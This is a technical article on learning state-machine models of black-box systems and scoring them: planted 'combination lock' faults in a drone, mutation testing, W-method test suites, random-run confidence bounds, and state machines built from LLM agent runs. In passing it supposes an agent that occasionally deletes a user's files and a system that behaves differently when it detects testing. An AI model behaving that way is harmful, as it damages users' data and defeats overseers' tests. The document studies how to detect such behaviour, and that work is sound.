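The rule planted in the drone generalises the rival's. While returning, the drone refuses the first $j - 1$ consecutive take-off commands and obeys the $j$-th by climbing and going back to F. Any other input resets the count. The changed drone has $j + 2$ states, because R splits into $j$ states, as it did for the rival. The pair check finds the shortest counterexample, which is t, b and then $j$ take-off commands.

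Vaandrager and Melse note in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) that Moore, who posed the problem of learning a machine's behaviour from outside, used machines like this as an example and called them combination locks. A lock takes very little code; for $j = 8$, the drone needs only a three-bit counter.

A random test of exactly $j + 2$ inputs triggers the planted rule only if every input is right, which has a probability of

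$$\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{j+2}$$

The table gives the consequences for three values of $j$. The last column assumes the tester sends random inputs in one run without resetting the drone.

| $j$ | States | Chance per short test | Short tests for a 95% chance of success | Average number of inputs in one unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 in 243 | 727 | 165 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 in 2,187 | 6,551 | 1,461 |
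| 8 | 10 | 1 in 59,049 | 176,894 | 39,369 |

Each additional command makes the rule about three times as hard to find, and would make it 77 times as hard with the printer's 77 inputs.

The length of the tests also matters. For $j = 8$, short tests need 590,490 inputs on average before one succeeds, 15 times as many as a single long run. A short test fails at the first wrong input, whereas in a long run the drone keeps returning to R, where the tester can try again. A planted rule can therefore show that a method fails because of how it divides its inputs into tests, even if it uses enough inputs in total.

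The trial should follow the same protocol as before, with two additions. Whoever plants the behaviour should leave some copies of the system unchanged, so the learning team cannot assume there is always something to find. Each version also needs many independent learning attempts to give a reliable detection rate, because random tests can find the behaviour by luck.

### How often learners find planted faults

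Software testers have planted faults since the 1970s, under the name of *mutation testing*. A tool makes many small changes to a program, each of which produces a *mutant*, and the testers count how many mutants their tests detect. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) defines the mutation score as

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants detected}}{\text{mutants that are not equivalent to the original}}$$

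The denominator is normally hard to determine because some changes don't affect the output, so no test can detect them. For example, a mutant of the drone with the take-off lock might stay in G1 after a low-battery signal instead of moving to G2. Since G1 and G2 behave the same, nobody can distinguish this mutant from the original from outside. With a reference machine, the pair check identifies such mutants exactly.

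In one industrial trial, model learning detected all 16 faults that engineers could switch on, one at a time, in a simulator of a device that measures particles in car exhaust. The engineers learned a model of each faulty version, and every one differed from the model of the normal version. Tests generated from a hand-written design model had missed two of these faults. Learning also uncovered a fault that nobody had planted, in which the simulator accepted commands in manual mode that it should have rejected.

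But the 16 faults were mostly easy to find. In 15 cases, the learner's first hypothesis was already correct, so there were no counterexamples to find. The other case needed a counterexample of at least five inputs. That fault was supposed to shorten the time the device was busy, but the programmers mistakenly changed the order of states as well, and the learner detected that change. The engineers concluded that their method would probably have missed the fault if the programmers had implemented it as intended.

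The set-up would also have missed the drone's planted rule for any $j$ above 1. To reduce the number of queries, the engineers assumed that a rejected command left the device unchanged, and the connecting program stopped exploring a sequence at the first rejection. On the drone, that would have ended every attempt to send a second take-off command. Such assumptions can be worthwhile. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) reports that knowledge about errors greatly reduces the number of interactions needed for systems in which errors persist. Planting a behaviour that violates the assumption shows what the assumption could hide.

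Detection rates are much lower for deeper faults. The RERS challenge, a competition for software-analysis tools, provides programs with built-in error states that only certain input sequences reach. In *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing*, Smetsers, Moerman and colleagues (2016) ran active learners on six programs from the 2015 challenge, for which the number of reachable error states was known. They obtained counterexamples from either the systematic W-method or a fuzzer. The table gives the best result for each source of counterexamples.

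| Program | Error states found with the W-method | Error states found with a fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| 2 | 15 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| 3 | 16 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| 4 | 1 of 23 | 21 of 23 |
| 5 | 15 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| 6 | 16 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

Overall, learning with the W-method found 82 of 176 error states (47%), and learning with the fuzzer found 140 (80%). Program 4 shows how misleading a finished model can be. The W-method produced a model with 21 states after four hours and 52 million queries. The learner reached 7,402 states in 16 minutes with tests that the fuzzer had taken a day to produce. More systematic testing did not necessarily help. On program 1, a far larger set of tests, which took 246 million queries and 13 hours, led to the same 19 error states as a set that took four seconds.

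The fuzzer, however, had information that an outsider may lack. It records which parts of the program each test executes, then keeps and modifies the tests that reach new code. It can do this without source code, although tests then take two to five times as long, but only if the tester can run the program file and observe it. This is not possible with a sealed drone or a remote server, so for such systems the 47% is the better guide to what a learner might find.

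The gap was smaller in the 2016 challenge. On nine programs, learning with randomised tests found 252 of the 273 error states that either approach found, and fuzzing alone found 271. The learner was still discovering new states every ten minutes on eight of these programs when the server restarted after a week. Nobody yet knew how many error states were reachable, so both detection rates could be too high.

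These rates also depend on which faults the programs contain. Suppose researchers plant ten rules with $j = 3$ in copies of the drone and ten with $j = 8$, then run 1,000 random tests on each copy, with each test just long enough to trigger that copy's rule. They can expect to find 98% of the first group and 2% of the second. The combined detection rate would be 50%, which is far from the rate for either group, so researchers should report the rate separately for each depth.

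## Scoring a model that agrees only in part

The pair check shows whether two machines are equivalent, but not how much they differ. The two-state drone model from the passive-learning example fails the check, and so would a model that predicted "climb" for every input. Researchers need a score to distinguish a nearly correct model from a useless one.

### Precision and recall

Some state machines have no outputs and only accept or reject sequences of events. In *Automated Comparison of State-Based Software Models*, Walkinshaw and Bogdanov compare two such machines by running test sequences on both and sorting the results into four groups.

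| | Learned model accepts | Learned model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference machine accepts** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Reference machine rejects** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Two ratios describe the errors:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

A model with low precision allows behaviour that the system doesn't have. A model with low recall leaves out behaviour that it does have. The *F1 score* combines the two and is high only if both are high:

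$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Counting how often the machines agree can be misleading. In a small example about a fictional text editor, Walkinshaw and Bogdanov ran 52 systematic tests on the true machine and a slightly wrong model. The two agreed on 48 tests, or 92%, but 45 of these were sequences that both machines reject. The model accepted only three of the seven sequences that the editor allows, a recall of 43%.

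To apply these measures to the drone, suppose it "accepts" a sequence if it refuses none of the commands. The two-state model never refuses a command, so its recall is 100%. The drone accepts 38,728 of the 59,049 possible sequences of ten inputs, so the model's precision is 66%.

If all outputs count, not only refusals, precision and recall are equal. Each machine gives exactly one response to each input sequence, so each wrong response from the model adds a behaviour that the drone lacks and omits one that it has. Both measures equal the share of input sequences for which the model gets every output right.

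When precision and recall differ, the way of combining them can decide which model looks better. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov compared two learning methods on a client for CVS, a version-control system. One used Markov models, which estimate how likely each event is to follow another, and the other used state merging. *Specificity* is the share of sequences rejected by the reference that the model also rejects, and the *balanced rate* is the average of recall and specificity.

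| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Specificity | Balanced rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | 0.948 | 0.529 | 0.679 | 0.997 | 0.763 |
| State merging | 0.471 | 0.800 | 0.593 | 0.893 | 0.847 |

The Markov model has the better F1 score, and the state-merging model has the better balanced rate. Recall matters most when checking that a dangerous sequence cannot happen, because replaying the model's sequences on the system can rule out false alarms but cannot reveal behaviour missing from the model.

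### Comparing states and transitions

Researchers can also compare the machines' structure by counting the states and transitions they share. *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (2026) points out that a direct comparison requires a one-to-one correspondence between the states. A learned model often has too many or too few states for that.

Walkinshaw and Bogdanov's algorithm, LTSDiff, looks for the best available match instead. It gives each pair of states, $a$ from one machine and $b$ from the other, a similarity score. For deterministic machines, the score is

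$$S(a, b) = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\sum \left(1 + k\,S(a', b')\right)}{m + u}$$

where $m$ is the number of outgoing transitions that the two states have in common and $u$ the number that only one of them has. The sum runs over the common transitions, which lead to the states $a'$ and $b'$. The factor $k$, normally 0.5, reduces the influence of more distant states. LTSDiff solves these equations for all pairs at once, does the same for incoming transitions and averages the two scores. It then starts from the pairs that match most clearly and works outwards. Any transitions left over at the end are the differences between the machines.

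The method also works on machines that are non-deterministic or have unreachable states, according to *A Multi-level Methodology for Behavioral Comparison of Software-Intensive Systems* (2022). It therefore suits rough drafts of a reference machine as well as finished ones.

For the drone, the natural match pairs G with A and F with B, and leaves R without a partner. Five of the model's six transitions are correct, so its structural precision is 83%. Those five are among the drone's nine transitions, so structural recall is 56%. The model's one wrong transition is for the low-battery signal in flight, which leads to A instead of to a separate state. Researchers can locate this error by comparing transitions, but not from a percentage of correct sequences.

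However, structural scores don't measure how much an error matters. The "ground" and "airborne" model in the first section gets the same two scores as the two-state model, since its only wrong transition is also the one for the low-battery signal in flight. But it correctly predicts what happens when a returning drone receives a landing command, and the two-state model doesn't. On sequences of ten inputs, the "airborne" model is right 53% of the time and the two-state model 37%.

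On the CVS client, the Markov model had a structural precision of 0.70 and the state-merging model 0.50, but the structural comparison also showed that they were mostly right about different parts of the machine, which the other scores had hidden. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov concluded that combining the two methods would probably work better than using either alone.

### How the score depends on the tests

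A systematic test suite for the drone can consist of just ten sequences. The suite reaches each of the three states, tries every input there, and then sends t. The output for t is different in each state, so it identifies the drone's final state. With duplicates removed, the sequences are t, tt, dt, bt, ttt, tdt, tbt, tbtt, tbdt and tbbt.

The two-state model gets the first six tests right and fails the last four, all of which continue after a low-battery signal in flight. It therefore scores 60%, but its results on other tests are very different.

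| Tests | Share that the model predicts correctly |
|---|---|
| The ten systematic sequences | 60% |
| The 28 individual outputs in those sequences | 82% |
| All sequences of three inputs | 93% |
| All sequences of ten inputs | 37% |
| All sequences of 20 inputs | 9% |
| Flights, if 1% have a low battery | at least 99% |

The last figure arises because the model is wrong only after a low-battery signal in flight and therefore reproduces every flight without one.

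The scores for sequences of a given length are exact, and nobody has to run all 3.5 billion sequences of 20 inputs to get them. Let $x_n$, $y_n$ and $z_n$ be the numbers of sequences of $n$ inputs on which the drone and the model have agreed throughout and reached the pairs (G, A), (F, B) and (R, A). The pair check in the previous section shows where each input leads from the first two pairs. In (R, A), only another low-battery signal gives the same output in both. This gives

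$$x_{n+1} = 2x_n + y_n, \qquad y_{n+1} = x_n + y_n, \qquad z_{n+1} = y_n + z_n$$

with $x_0 = 1$ and $y_0 = z_0 = 0$. After three inputs the total is 13 + 8 + 4 = 25 of 27 sequences, and after ten it is 21,891 of 59,049.

In *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality*, Clun, Shin and colleagues (2022) developed a method of this kind for larger machines. They wanted to replace the usual approach, which estimates precision by generating random sequences from the learned model and counting how many the reference accepts. To estimate recall, it generates sequences from the reference and counts how many the learned model accepts, as *Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications of Dynamic Systems* (2018) describes.

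Precision measured on random sequences depends on when those sequences end, which the researcher has to decide. In one of Clun and colleagues' examples, the generator stops with a fixed probability at each step where it is allowed to. If that probability is 1, every sequence is empty, the model and the reference both accept it, and precision is 100%. As the probability falls, the sequences get longer and precision approaches 20%, because the reference rejects four in five of the longer sequences that the model accepts. A researcher could therefore report any precision between 20% and 100% for the same model.

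The effect was also large on benchmark models. Clun and colleagues assessed 82 learned models, two for each of 41 reference machines. Changing the stopping probability from 0.5 to 0.02 raised the average sequence length from 2 to 49 events and changed a model's recall by 52 percentage points on average. Exact counting finished within two days for 61 of the models. For 54 of those, each model's recall ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the maximum sequence length.

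Systematic suites avoid the random choices, but they can rank models wrongly. In another example, one model wrongly rejected 11 sequences of up to ten events and a second wrongly rejected 64. Tests generated by the W-method, which also produces the drone's ten sequences, gave the first model a recall of 96% and the second model 98%. Each test counted once, however many wrong sequences it represented.

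Clun and colleagues recommend reporting the score separately for each sequence length. Researchers who know how long a system's real runs are can weight the lengths accordingly. This works only for the reference system, because the counting requires both machines and only one is available for the opaque system.

Often the only practical test is agreement on *held-out runs*, recorded runs that the researchers set aside before learning. The accuracy of MELA's models was measured this way. Held-out runs show whether the model has memorised its data, but they come from the same source as the runs used for learning, so behaviour missing from one set tends to be missing from the other. If 1% of flights have a low battery, a held-out set of 100 flights has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case the two-state model would score 100%.

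### Weighting errors by consequence

An operator can tell from a score based on real use how often the model will be wrong. The score counts all errors equally, although some hardly matter and others could cause a crash.

Suppose that in the 1% of flights with a low battery, the operator sends a landing command while the drone is returning. The two-state model predicts that nothing will happen, but the drone descends. An operator who relied on the model might send the command over water. A second model has all three states, but predicts "descend" instead of "none" when the drone receives a landing command on the ground. If operators send this unnecessary command in 5% of flights, the second model is right in 95% of flights and the two-state model in 99%.

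The expected cost of a model's errors per flight is

$$C = \sum_e p_e c_e$$

where $p_e$ is the probability of error $e$ in a flight and $c_e$ its cost. If an unexpected descent costs 100 times as much as a wrong prediction on the ground, the two-state model has an expected cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the second model 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The model with the lower score is 20 times better.

The factor of 100 is a judgement, and someone who had already seen the models could choose a factor that favoured one of them. The people responsible for the system's safety should therefore set the weights before the trial, along with the other settings. They should also publish the unweighted scores, so that readers can apply different weights.

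A simpler protection is to score each state separately. The two-state model gives the right output for all three inputs while the drone is in G or F, but for only one of the three while it is in R. The average over the three states is 78%, and it stays the same however rarely the drone returns with a low battery. The lowest score, 33%, shows the problem even more clearly.

Sharma and colleagues, who judged runs of a computer-operating agent, acknowledge that their accuracy figure counts all mistakes equally, although overlooking a real bug may do more harm than raising a false alarm.

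### State labels from two drone autopilots

Sometimes a log of the reference system's internal state is available, but nobody has extracted a complete state machine from the system. Researchers can then test whether a method recovers the right state at each moment.

Ataiefard, Mashhadi and colleagues (2021) did this with two drone autopilots in *Deep State Inference*. MicroPilot is a commercial autopilot with about 500,000 lines of code. Its maker took part in the study, and the company's tests provided 888 usable simulated flights with up to 25 states, such as taking off, climbing and landing. Paparazzi is open source and had no tests of whole flights, so the team wrote a program to generate them and recorded 378 runs with up to 20 states.

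Five times a second, the researchers recorded five sensor readings (pitch, roll, yaw, altitude and airspeed) and five commands to the aircraft's controls (elevator, aileron, rudder, throttle and flaps). They trained a neural network to infer the autopilot's state from these ten signals. Its first five layers are convolutional, meaning they detect short patterns in the signals, from 0.6 to 4 seconds long. Two recurrent layers then carry information forward through the flight, so earlier events can affect the result. The final layers assign a state to every time step.

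In a separate comparison on MicroPilot, the full network had an F1 score of 91% for states. The score fell to 78% without the recurrent layers, which give the network memory, and to 86% without the convolutional layers.

The researchers scored the timing of state changes with a tolerance $\tau$ of one, three or five seconds. A detected change is a true positive if a real change occurred less than $\tau$ away, and a false positive otherwise. A real change is a false negative if no change was detected less than $\tau$ away. For the states themselves, the researchers calculated precision and recall for each state and averaged each measure across states, so a rare state counted as much as a common one.

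The table gives F1 scores on test flights. The baselines for state changes are standard algorithms that look for shifts in the signals' statistical pattern. The best baseline for states was a decision tree given only a few seconds of the flight at a time.

| | MicroPilot: network | MicroPilot: best baseline | Paparazzi: network | Paparazzi: best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes, within 1 second | 66% | 33% | 48% | 34% |
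| Changes, within 3 seconds | 78% | 42% | 87% | 68% |
| Changes, within 5 seconds | 85% | 44% | 94% | 83% |
| States | 90% | 77% | 84% | 69% |

For Paparazzi's states, the paper gives 84% in its table of results but 82% in the text. The thesis behind the study, *Black-box Behavioral Model Inference for Autopilot Software Systems* (Mashhadi Ebrahim, 2020), also gives 82%. The paper also reports a gain of nearly 48% over the baselines for Paparazzi's state changes, but this figure compares the network before and after the team adjusted its settings. The gain over the best baselines was between 13% and 43%.

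The 94% for Paparazzi was much easier to achieve than the 85% for MicroPilot. Paparazzi's flights lasted a little over six minutes on average and had about 22 state changes. The periods within five seconds of a change therefore add up to more than half of a flight, if they don't overlap, so a detection placed at random has a good chance of counting as correct. On MicroPilot, one baseline scattered detections across the whole flight and found 92% of the changes, with a precision of only 14%. On Paparazzi, the same baseline found every change with a precision of 49%, which gave it an F1 score of 65% even though its detections carried very little information. At a tolerance of one second, its precision on Paparazzi was 12%, so the network's F1 score of 48% at that tolerance is a better indication of what the network had learned.

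The results for MicroPilot are strong evidence that an autopilot's signals reveal much of its internal state. The evidence is weaker for short or rare states, because the network tended to miss changes that followed each other quickly and the test set contained only about 44 flights.

Ataiefard and colleagues' network gives a sequence of states over time, not a state machine. It doesn't identify the input that caused each change or predict what another input would have done. A further learning step could build a state machine from the network's state labels, but errors in the labels would carry over. About one in five of the changes that the network detected on MicroPilot were not within five seconds of a real change, and each of these could become a transition that the autopilot doesn't have.

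The researchers also had more access than testers of an opaque autopilot would. They inserted logging code into MicroPilot, though they say a program around its interface could have recorded the same signals. They modified Paparazzi to report its data five times a second instead of twice. More importantly, the network learned from flights labelled with the true states from the simulation. For an opaque autopilot, an expert would have to label flights by looking at the signals, and the researchers didn't measure how accurately experts can do this.

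Labels also played a part in choosing the settings. With those that had worked for MicroPilot, the network scored 66% on Paparazzi's states, slightly below the decision tree. It overtook the decision tree only after the team had compared 520 configurations on labelled Paparazzi flights. (The team also tried reusing the trained MicroPilot network on Paparazzi, with only five labelled flights.)

### AI agents without a reference machine

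AI agents based on language models usually have neither a reference machine nor a log of true states. Cho and colleagues therefore had to find substitutes for both. Their twelve datasets each contain between 184 and 8,337 runs from agents that write code, browse the web, operate desktop computers or answer customers. They built each machine from 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. Each machine records only the type of the last action.

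Their main score is *replay fitness*, the share of the actions in a run that the machine can follow:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{\text{actions that the machine can follow}}{\text{all actions in the run}}$$

On held-out runs, average fitness was at least 0.997 in every dataset, with machines of 7 to 43 states. However, fitness, like recall, does not penalise a machine for accepting too much. When Cho and colleagues gave the same runs to a standard state-merging algorithm, it merged everything into a single state, producing a useless machine that accepted any sequence of known actions and still had perfect fitness.

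To measure something like precision, they needed runs that the machine should reject. They made some by choosing actions at random and others by shuffling the actions of real runs. On eight datasets, their machines rejected all the random runs and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones. Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the researchers deleted a single action from a run, the machines rejected 61% to 98% of the altered runs, depending on the dataset.

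These tests rule out the one-state machine, but they are a weak substitute for a reference. The agent may be able to produce some of the shuffled runs, so rejecting them may be an error. The machines also accept any run in which each action has followed the previous one somewhere in the data, even if the agent would never produce the whole run.

Rare behaviour can disappear from the machine with little effect on either score. The method drops a transition that occurs only once in all the runs, unless it is the only way to continue from its starting state. If an agent deleted a user's files once in 5,000 runs, the machine might not include the deletion, and fitness would hardly change.

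Cho and colleagues also calculate how many runs they need to observe every transition. If there are $r$ transitions, each occurs in a run with probability at least $p$, and the runs are independent, then

$$N \geq \frac{1}{p} \ln \frac{r}{\varepsilon}$$

runs are enough to observe all of them with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, a minimum probability of 1% and a 5% risk of missing one, this gives 693 runs. For transitions that occur in one run in 10,000, the same formula gives about 69,000 runs, far more than any of the datasets contains.

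Task success is another substitute for ground truth, and nine of the datasets record it. Cho and colleagues used the machines to predict failure and scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Replay fitness did no better than guessing, which gives 0.5, because failed runs also consist of familiar steps. Predictions scored between 0.70 and 0.94 when they were based on how often a run visited each state, what happened there and how unusual its transitions were.

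Some of these failures could have been predicted without a state machine. On the coding agent, simple statistics such as run length and the mix of actions gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.80 for the machine's features. The improvement is evidence that the states contain useful information about failure, but a model can predict failures well and still be wrong about what the agent will do next.

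The same agent gives another example of a score that depends on the test data. A simple monitor based on the machine flagged failing runs after about a third of their steps, with an F1 score of 0.904. But 84% of this agent's runs fail, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored 0.914. Flagging every run does not raise AUROC, and the monitor's AUROC at roughly the same point in a run was only 0.66.

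Planted faults can show whether particular runs should fail, even when no machine is available. Sharma and colleagues knew which runs should fail because they had removed a software extension themselves. Their model judged all 25 test runs correctly. Even if those runs had been independent, a model that was right only 89% of the time would do this about once in 20 attempts.

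## Testing the opaque system itself

The opaque system has no reference machine, so testers can only run it and compare its outputs with the learned model's predictions or with a written requirement. If the outputs contradict the model's predictions, the model is wrong. If they match, how strongly that supports the model depends on which tests the testers ran and what they assume about the system.

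### Moore's result

In 1956, Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify an unknown machine, because there are always other machines that would give the same outputs in that experiment but behave differently on untested inputs.

Vaandrager and Melse give a short argument for this. If the longest test has $N$ inputs, one can take the machine that the tests appear to describe and add a counter that starts at zero after each reset and goes up by one with every input. The new machine responds exactly like the original for the first $N$ inputs and differently after that, so it passes every test. It is finite because the counter can stop at $N$. For the three-state drone, it has at most $3(N + 1)$ states. Running a longer test does not help, since the same construction works with a larger $N$.

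Real software can do this by accident, for example when a counter overflows after weeks of operation.

Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that observations can show that a system has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. If the drone is deterministic and the resets work, the three different rows in L\*'s table prove that it has at least three states, but they can't rule out a fourth.

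The planted take-off rule shows that a few extra states can mislead a learner. With $j = 3$, the returning drone obeys the third take-off command in a row and has five states. As with the rival drone, L\* receives the same 30 answers as from the plain drone, so it returns the same three-state model. With $j = 2$, L\* would have detected the rule, because its table includes the sequence t, b, t, t.

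### The W-method

To get a guarantee from finitely many tests, testers have to assume something about the system. Traditionally, they assume that it has at most $k$ more states than the model. A test suite is *k-complete* if every system that satisfies this assumption and passes all the tests is equivalent to the model.

M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found a way to build such suites in the 1970s, now known as the W-method. Each test brings the system to a state in the model, applies a middle sequence of up to $k + 1$ inputs, and then applies inputs that identify the state the system has reached. In symbols, the suite is

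$$T = P \cdot I^{\leq k+1} \cdot W$$

where $P$ contains an *access sequence* for each state in the model, $I^{\leq k+1}$ contains all sequences of up to $k + 1$ inputs, including the empty one, and $W$ contains the identifying sequences. The number of tests, before removing duplicates, is

$$|P| \times \left(1 + |I| + |I|^2 + \dots + |I|^{k+1}\right) \times |W|$$

For the drone, the access sequences are the empty sequence for G, t for F, and t followed by b for R. The identifying input is t. With $k = 0$ and duplicates removed, these give the ten tests used for scoring in the previous section.

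| Extra states allowed ($k$) | Tests | Tests without duplicates | Guarantee covers systems with up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 3 states |
| 1 | 39 | 31 | 4 states |
| 2 | 120 | 94 | 5 states |
| 7 | 29,523 | 22,963 | 10 states |

The shortest sequence that reveals the planted rule with $j = 3$ is t, b, t, t, t. The suite for $k = 0$ does not contain it because the longest test in that suite has only four inputs. The suite for $k = 1$ contains it as the access sequence (t, b), followed by the middle sequence (t, t) and then the identifying input t.

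This is luck, because the guarantee for $k = 1$ only covers systems with up to four states, and the changed drone has five. A drone that instead ignored a landing command after two refused take-off commands would also have five states, but it would pass all 39 tests, since none of them includes the sequence t, b, t, t, d. Only the suite for $k = 2$ is certain to catch both rules.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument, which Kruger and colleagues present formally. The tests with an empty middle sequence show that the three access sequences lead to three different states of the system. If the system has at most $k$ other states, each is at most $k$ inputs away from one of these three, because the shortest path to it enters a new state at every step. Middle sequences of up to $k$ inputs therefore reach every state. Adding one more input then tests every transition, and the identifying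 input shows which model state the next state corresponds to. If all the outputs match, the pairs of corresponding states form a bisimulation, so the system and the model are equivalent.

The number of tests roughly triples with each extra state because the drone has three inputs. For the rule with $j = 8$, the drone has ten states and the guarantee requires 29,523 tests. At two minutes per test, these would take 41 days of continuous flying, compared with four hours for the 120 tests.

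Larger input alphabets make this much worse. The printer controller has 3,410 states and 77 inputs, with about three test queries per state. Allowing for one extra state would take about 61 million tests, or eight and a half hours at half a millisecond each. Allowing for two would take 4.7 billion tests and 27 days, and allowing for three would take almost six years. The start-up rule that needed one input eight times in a row was far beyond what such a guarantee could practically cover.

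Testers of an opaque system also have little basis for choosing $k$. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. A limit of two or three extra states therefore usually reflects how many tests the testers can run, and the guarantee holds only if the system is within that limit.

### Assumptions that cover more systems

Vaandrager and Melse propose limiting the distance to the extra states instead of their number. Testers assume that every state of the system can be reached by a sequence in $A$, the set of access sequences, followed by at most $k$ further inputs. A suite is *k-A-complete* if it detects every fault in such systems and also detects every system in which two sequences in $A$ lead to states that behave alike.

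The W-method's suites provably meet this stronger standard already, so the same tests rule out many more systems. The 120 tests for the drone now cover systems with up to 31 states instead of five, as long as each state is within two inputs of a state reached by an access sequence. A learned model of how a FreeBSD server implements TCP, an internet protocol, has 55 states and 13 inputs. Its suite for $k = 2$ covers systems with up to 9,309 states instead of 57.

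However, the new assumption does not help with a combination lock. With $j = 8$, the drone's last returning state is seven inputs beyond t, b, so testers still need $k = 7$ and all 29,523 tests. The assumption suits software whose unexpected states are numerous but easy to enter.

Some newer methods produce fewer tests than the W-method for the same limit on the number of states, but this can weaken the broader guarantee. In one of Vaandrager and Melse's examples, a turnstile unlocks when someone inserts a coin. The SPYH method checks the two-state model with five tests, which are enough if the real turnstile has at most three states. Vaandrager and Melse constructed a five-state turnstile that passes all five tests but responds differently from the model to coin, push, coin, push. Each of its states can be reached by an access sequence followed by at most one input, so the W-method's suite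 for $k = 1$ detects it.

Reducing the number of tests requires a further assumption. Kruger and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine that takes one-euro coins and has buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. In an early two-state model, the espresso and tea buttons do nothing. The W-method's suite for $k = 2$ has 112 tests, but only 12 remain if the middle sequences leave out these two buttons. The real machine can hold two euros and sell two coffees, and the 12 tests still detect that the model is wrong about this.

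The assumption behind the smaller suite was partly false, because espresso costs two euros and its button works once the machine holds that much. The tests found the error anyway, but they might not have if the missing behaviour had depended on the espresso button. Kruger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check from outside whether such an assumption holds for a black box.

There is some evidence that systematic tests are useful even when their assumptions fail. Vaandrager and Melse describe experiments by Felix Hübner and colleagues, who automatically planted faults in software for a speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W-method and a close variant were significantly better at detecting faults than conventional random testing, including faults outside the range that the guarantee covered. But nobody has yet checked how many of those faults satisfied the new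 distance limit, so it is unclear how realistic k-A-completeness is. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for a more general class of automata.

### What random runs support

Testers who do not want to assume anything about the number or position of states can instead test a random sample of runs. This gives an upper limit on how often the system fails. A failure can be any run in which the system contradicts the model or violates a requirement.

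If a fraction $p$ of runs fail, the probability that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1 - p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Ayoughi and colleagues had six test runs for the climbing autopilot and 500 for the intrusion detector. If the runs were independent, a perfect score supports an error rate below 39% for the autopilot and below 0.6% for the detector.

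These limits apply only to the distribution from which the testers drew the runs. Suppose they send the drone random sequences of five inputs. The planted rule with $j = 3$ appears in one sequence in 243, so 299 tests have a 29% chance of missing it. If they miss it, the testers will conclude, correctly, that the model is wrong on fewer than 1% of such sequences, but the drone will still climb with a low battery on the third command. In real flights, a worried operator might press the take-off button repeatedly, which would make the sequence far more common than in random tests. The limits also assume that the system behaves the same outside tests, which may be false for a system that can detect them.

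Repeated attempts can also make the stated confidence level too high. A learner usually proposes several models before one passes. If ten successive models are each wrong in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one passes 299 runs is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single model. Testers can avoid this by settling on a model and then drawing a fresh sample.

A regulator can apply the same reasoning without learning a model. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure in which the regulator writes safety requirements, records a closed robot's runs and scores each run against each requirement. The score is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it, and a larger margin puts the score further from zero. A brief, slight breach of a speed limit therefore scores better than a large one. The regulator looks at the total score, the worst score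 and the average score among violations, and sends recommendations to the developer.

Sakano and colleagues tried this on a racing game, with 100 recorded runs of the trained driver, and on a small mobile robot. After the developer retrained the systems in response to the scores, the share of runs that satisfied a requirement rose by an average of 43.8% across six requirements. But the worst violation became less severe for only three of the six, so typical behaviour can improve without the most dangerous cases improving.

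The racing runs all used the same track under fixed conditions, and differed only because the driver's decisions involved chance. Even 100 runs without a violation would have supported only the claim that the violation rate on that track was below 3%, and would have given no evidence about other tracks. Sakano and colleagues say that their method does not address how to cover more situations or find rare events.

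### Black-box checking

Learning a model and testing a requirement can help each other. *Black-box checking*, which Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed in 1999, uses a learned model to decide which runs are most likely to violate a requirement. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, describe the steps:

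1. Learn a first model of the system.
2. Use a *model checker*, a program that searches all behaviours of a model, to see whether the model satisfies the requirement.
3. If the model violates it, replay the violating inputs on the system. If the system does the same, report a fault. If not, give the run to the learner as a counterexample and return to step 2 with the corrected model.
4. If the model satisfies the requirement, run conformance tests on the system. If a test contradicts the model, correct the model and return to step 2. If all tests pass, report that there is no evidence of a violation.

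A requirement for the drone might be that after it outputs "turn", it must not climb until it has output "descend". The two-state model from the passive-learning example violates this, because it predicts a climb after t, b, t. The testers replay these inputs, and the drone rejects the last command. The drone therefore meets the requirement on this run, and the model's prediction was wrong. The learner uses this result to separate the returning state from the ground state.

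The corrected three-state model satisfies the requirement, so the testers move on to conformance tests. If the drone contains the planted rule with $j = 3$, the 12-test suite finds no mismatch with the model, and the procedure ends with no evidence of a violation. The 39-test suite includes the input sequence t, b, t, t, t, and the drone climbs. This run shows that the model is wrong and that the drone violates the requirement.

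A requirement helps expose a wrong model only if the error makes the model predict a violation. The "ground" and "airborne" model from the first section also lacks the returning state, but it never predicts a climb after "turn". The model checker would therefore accept it, and the conformance tests would have to find the error.

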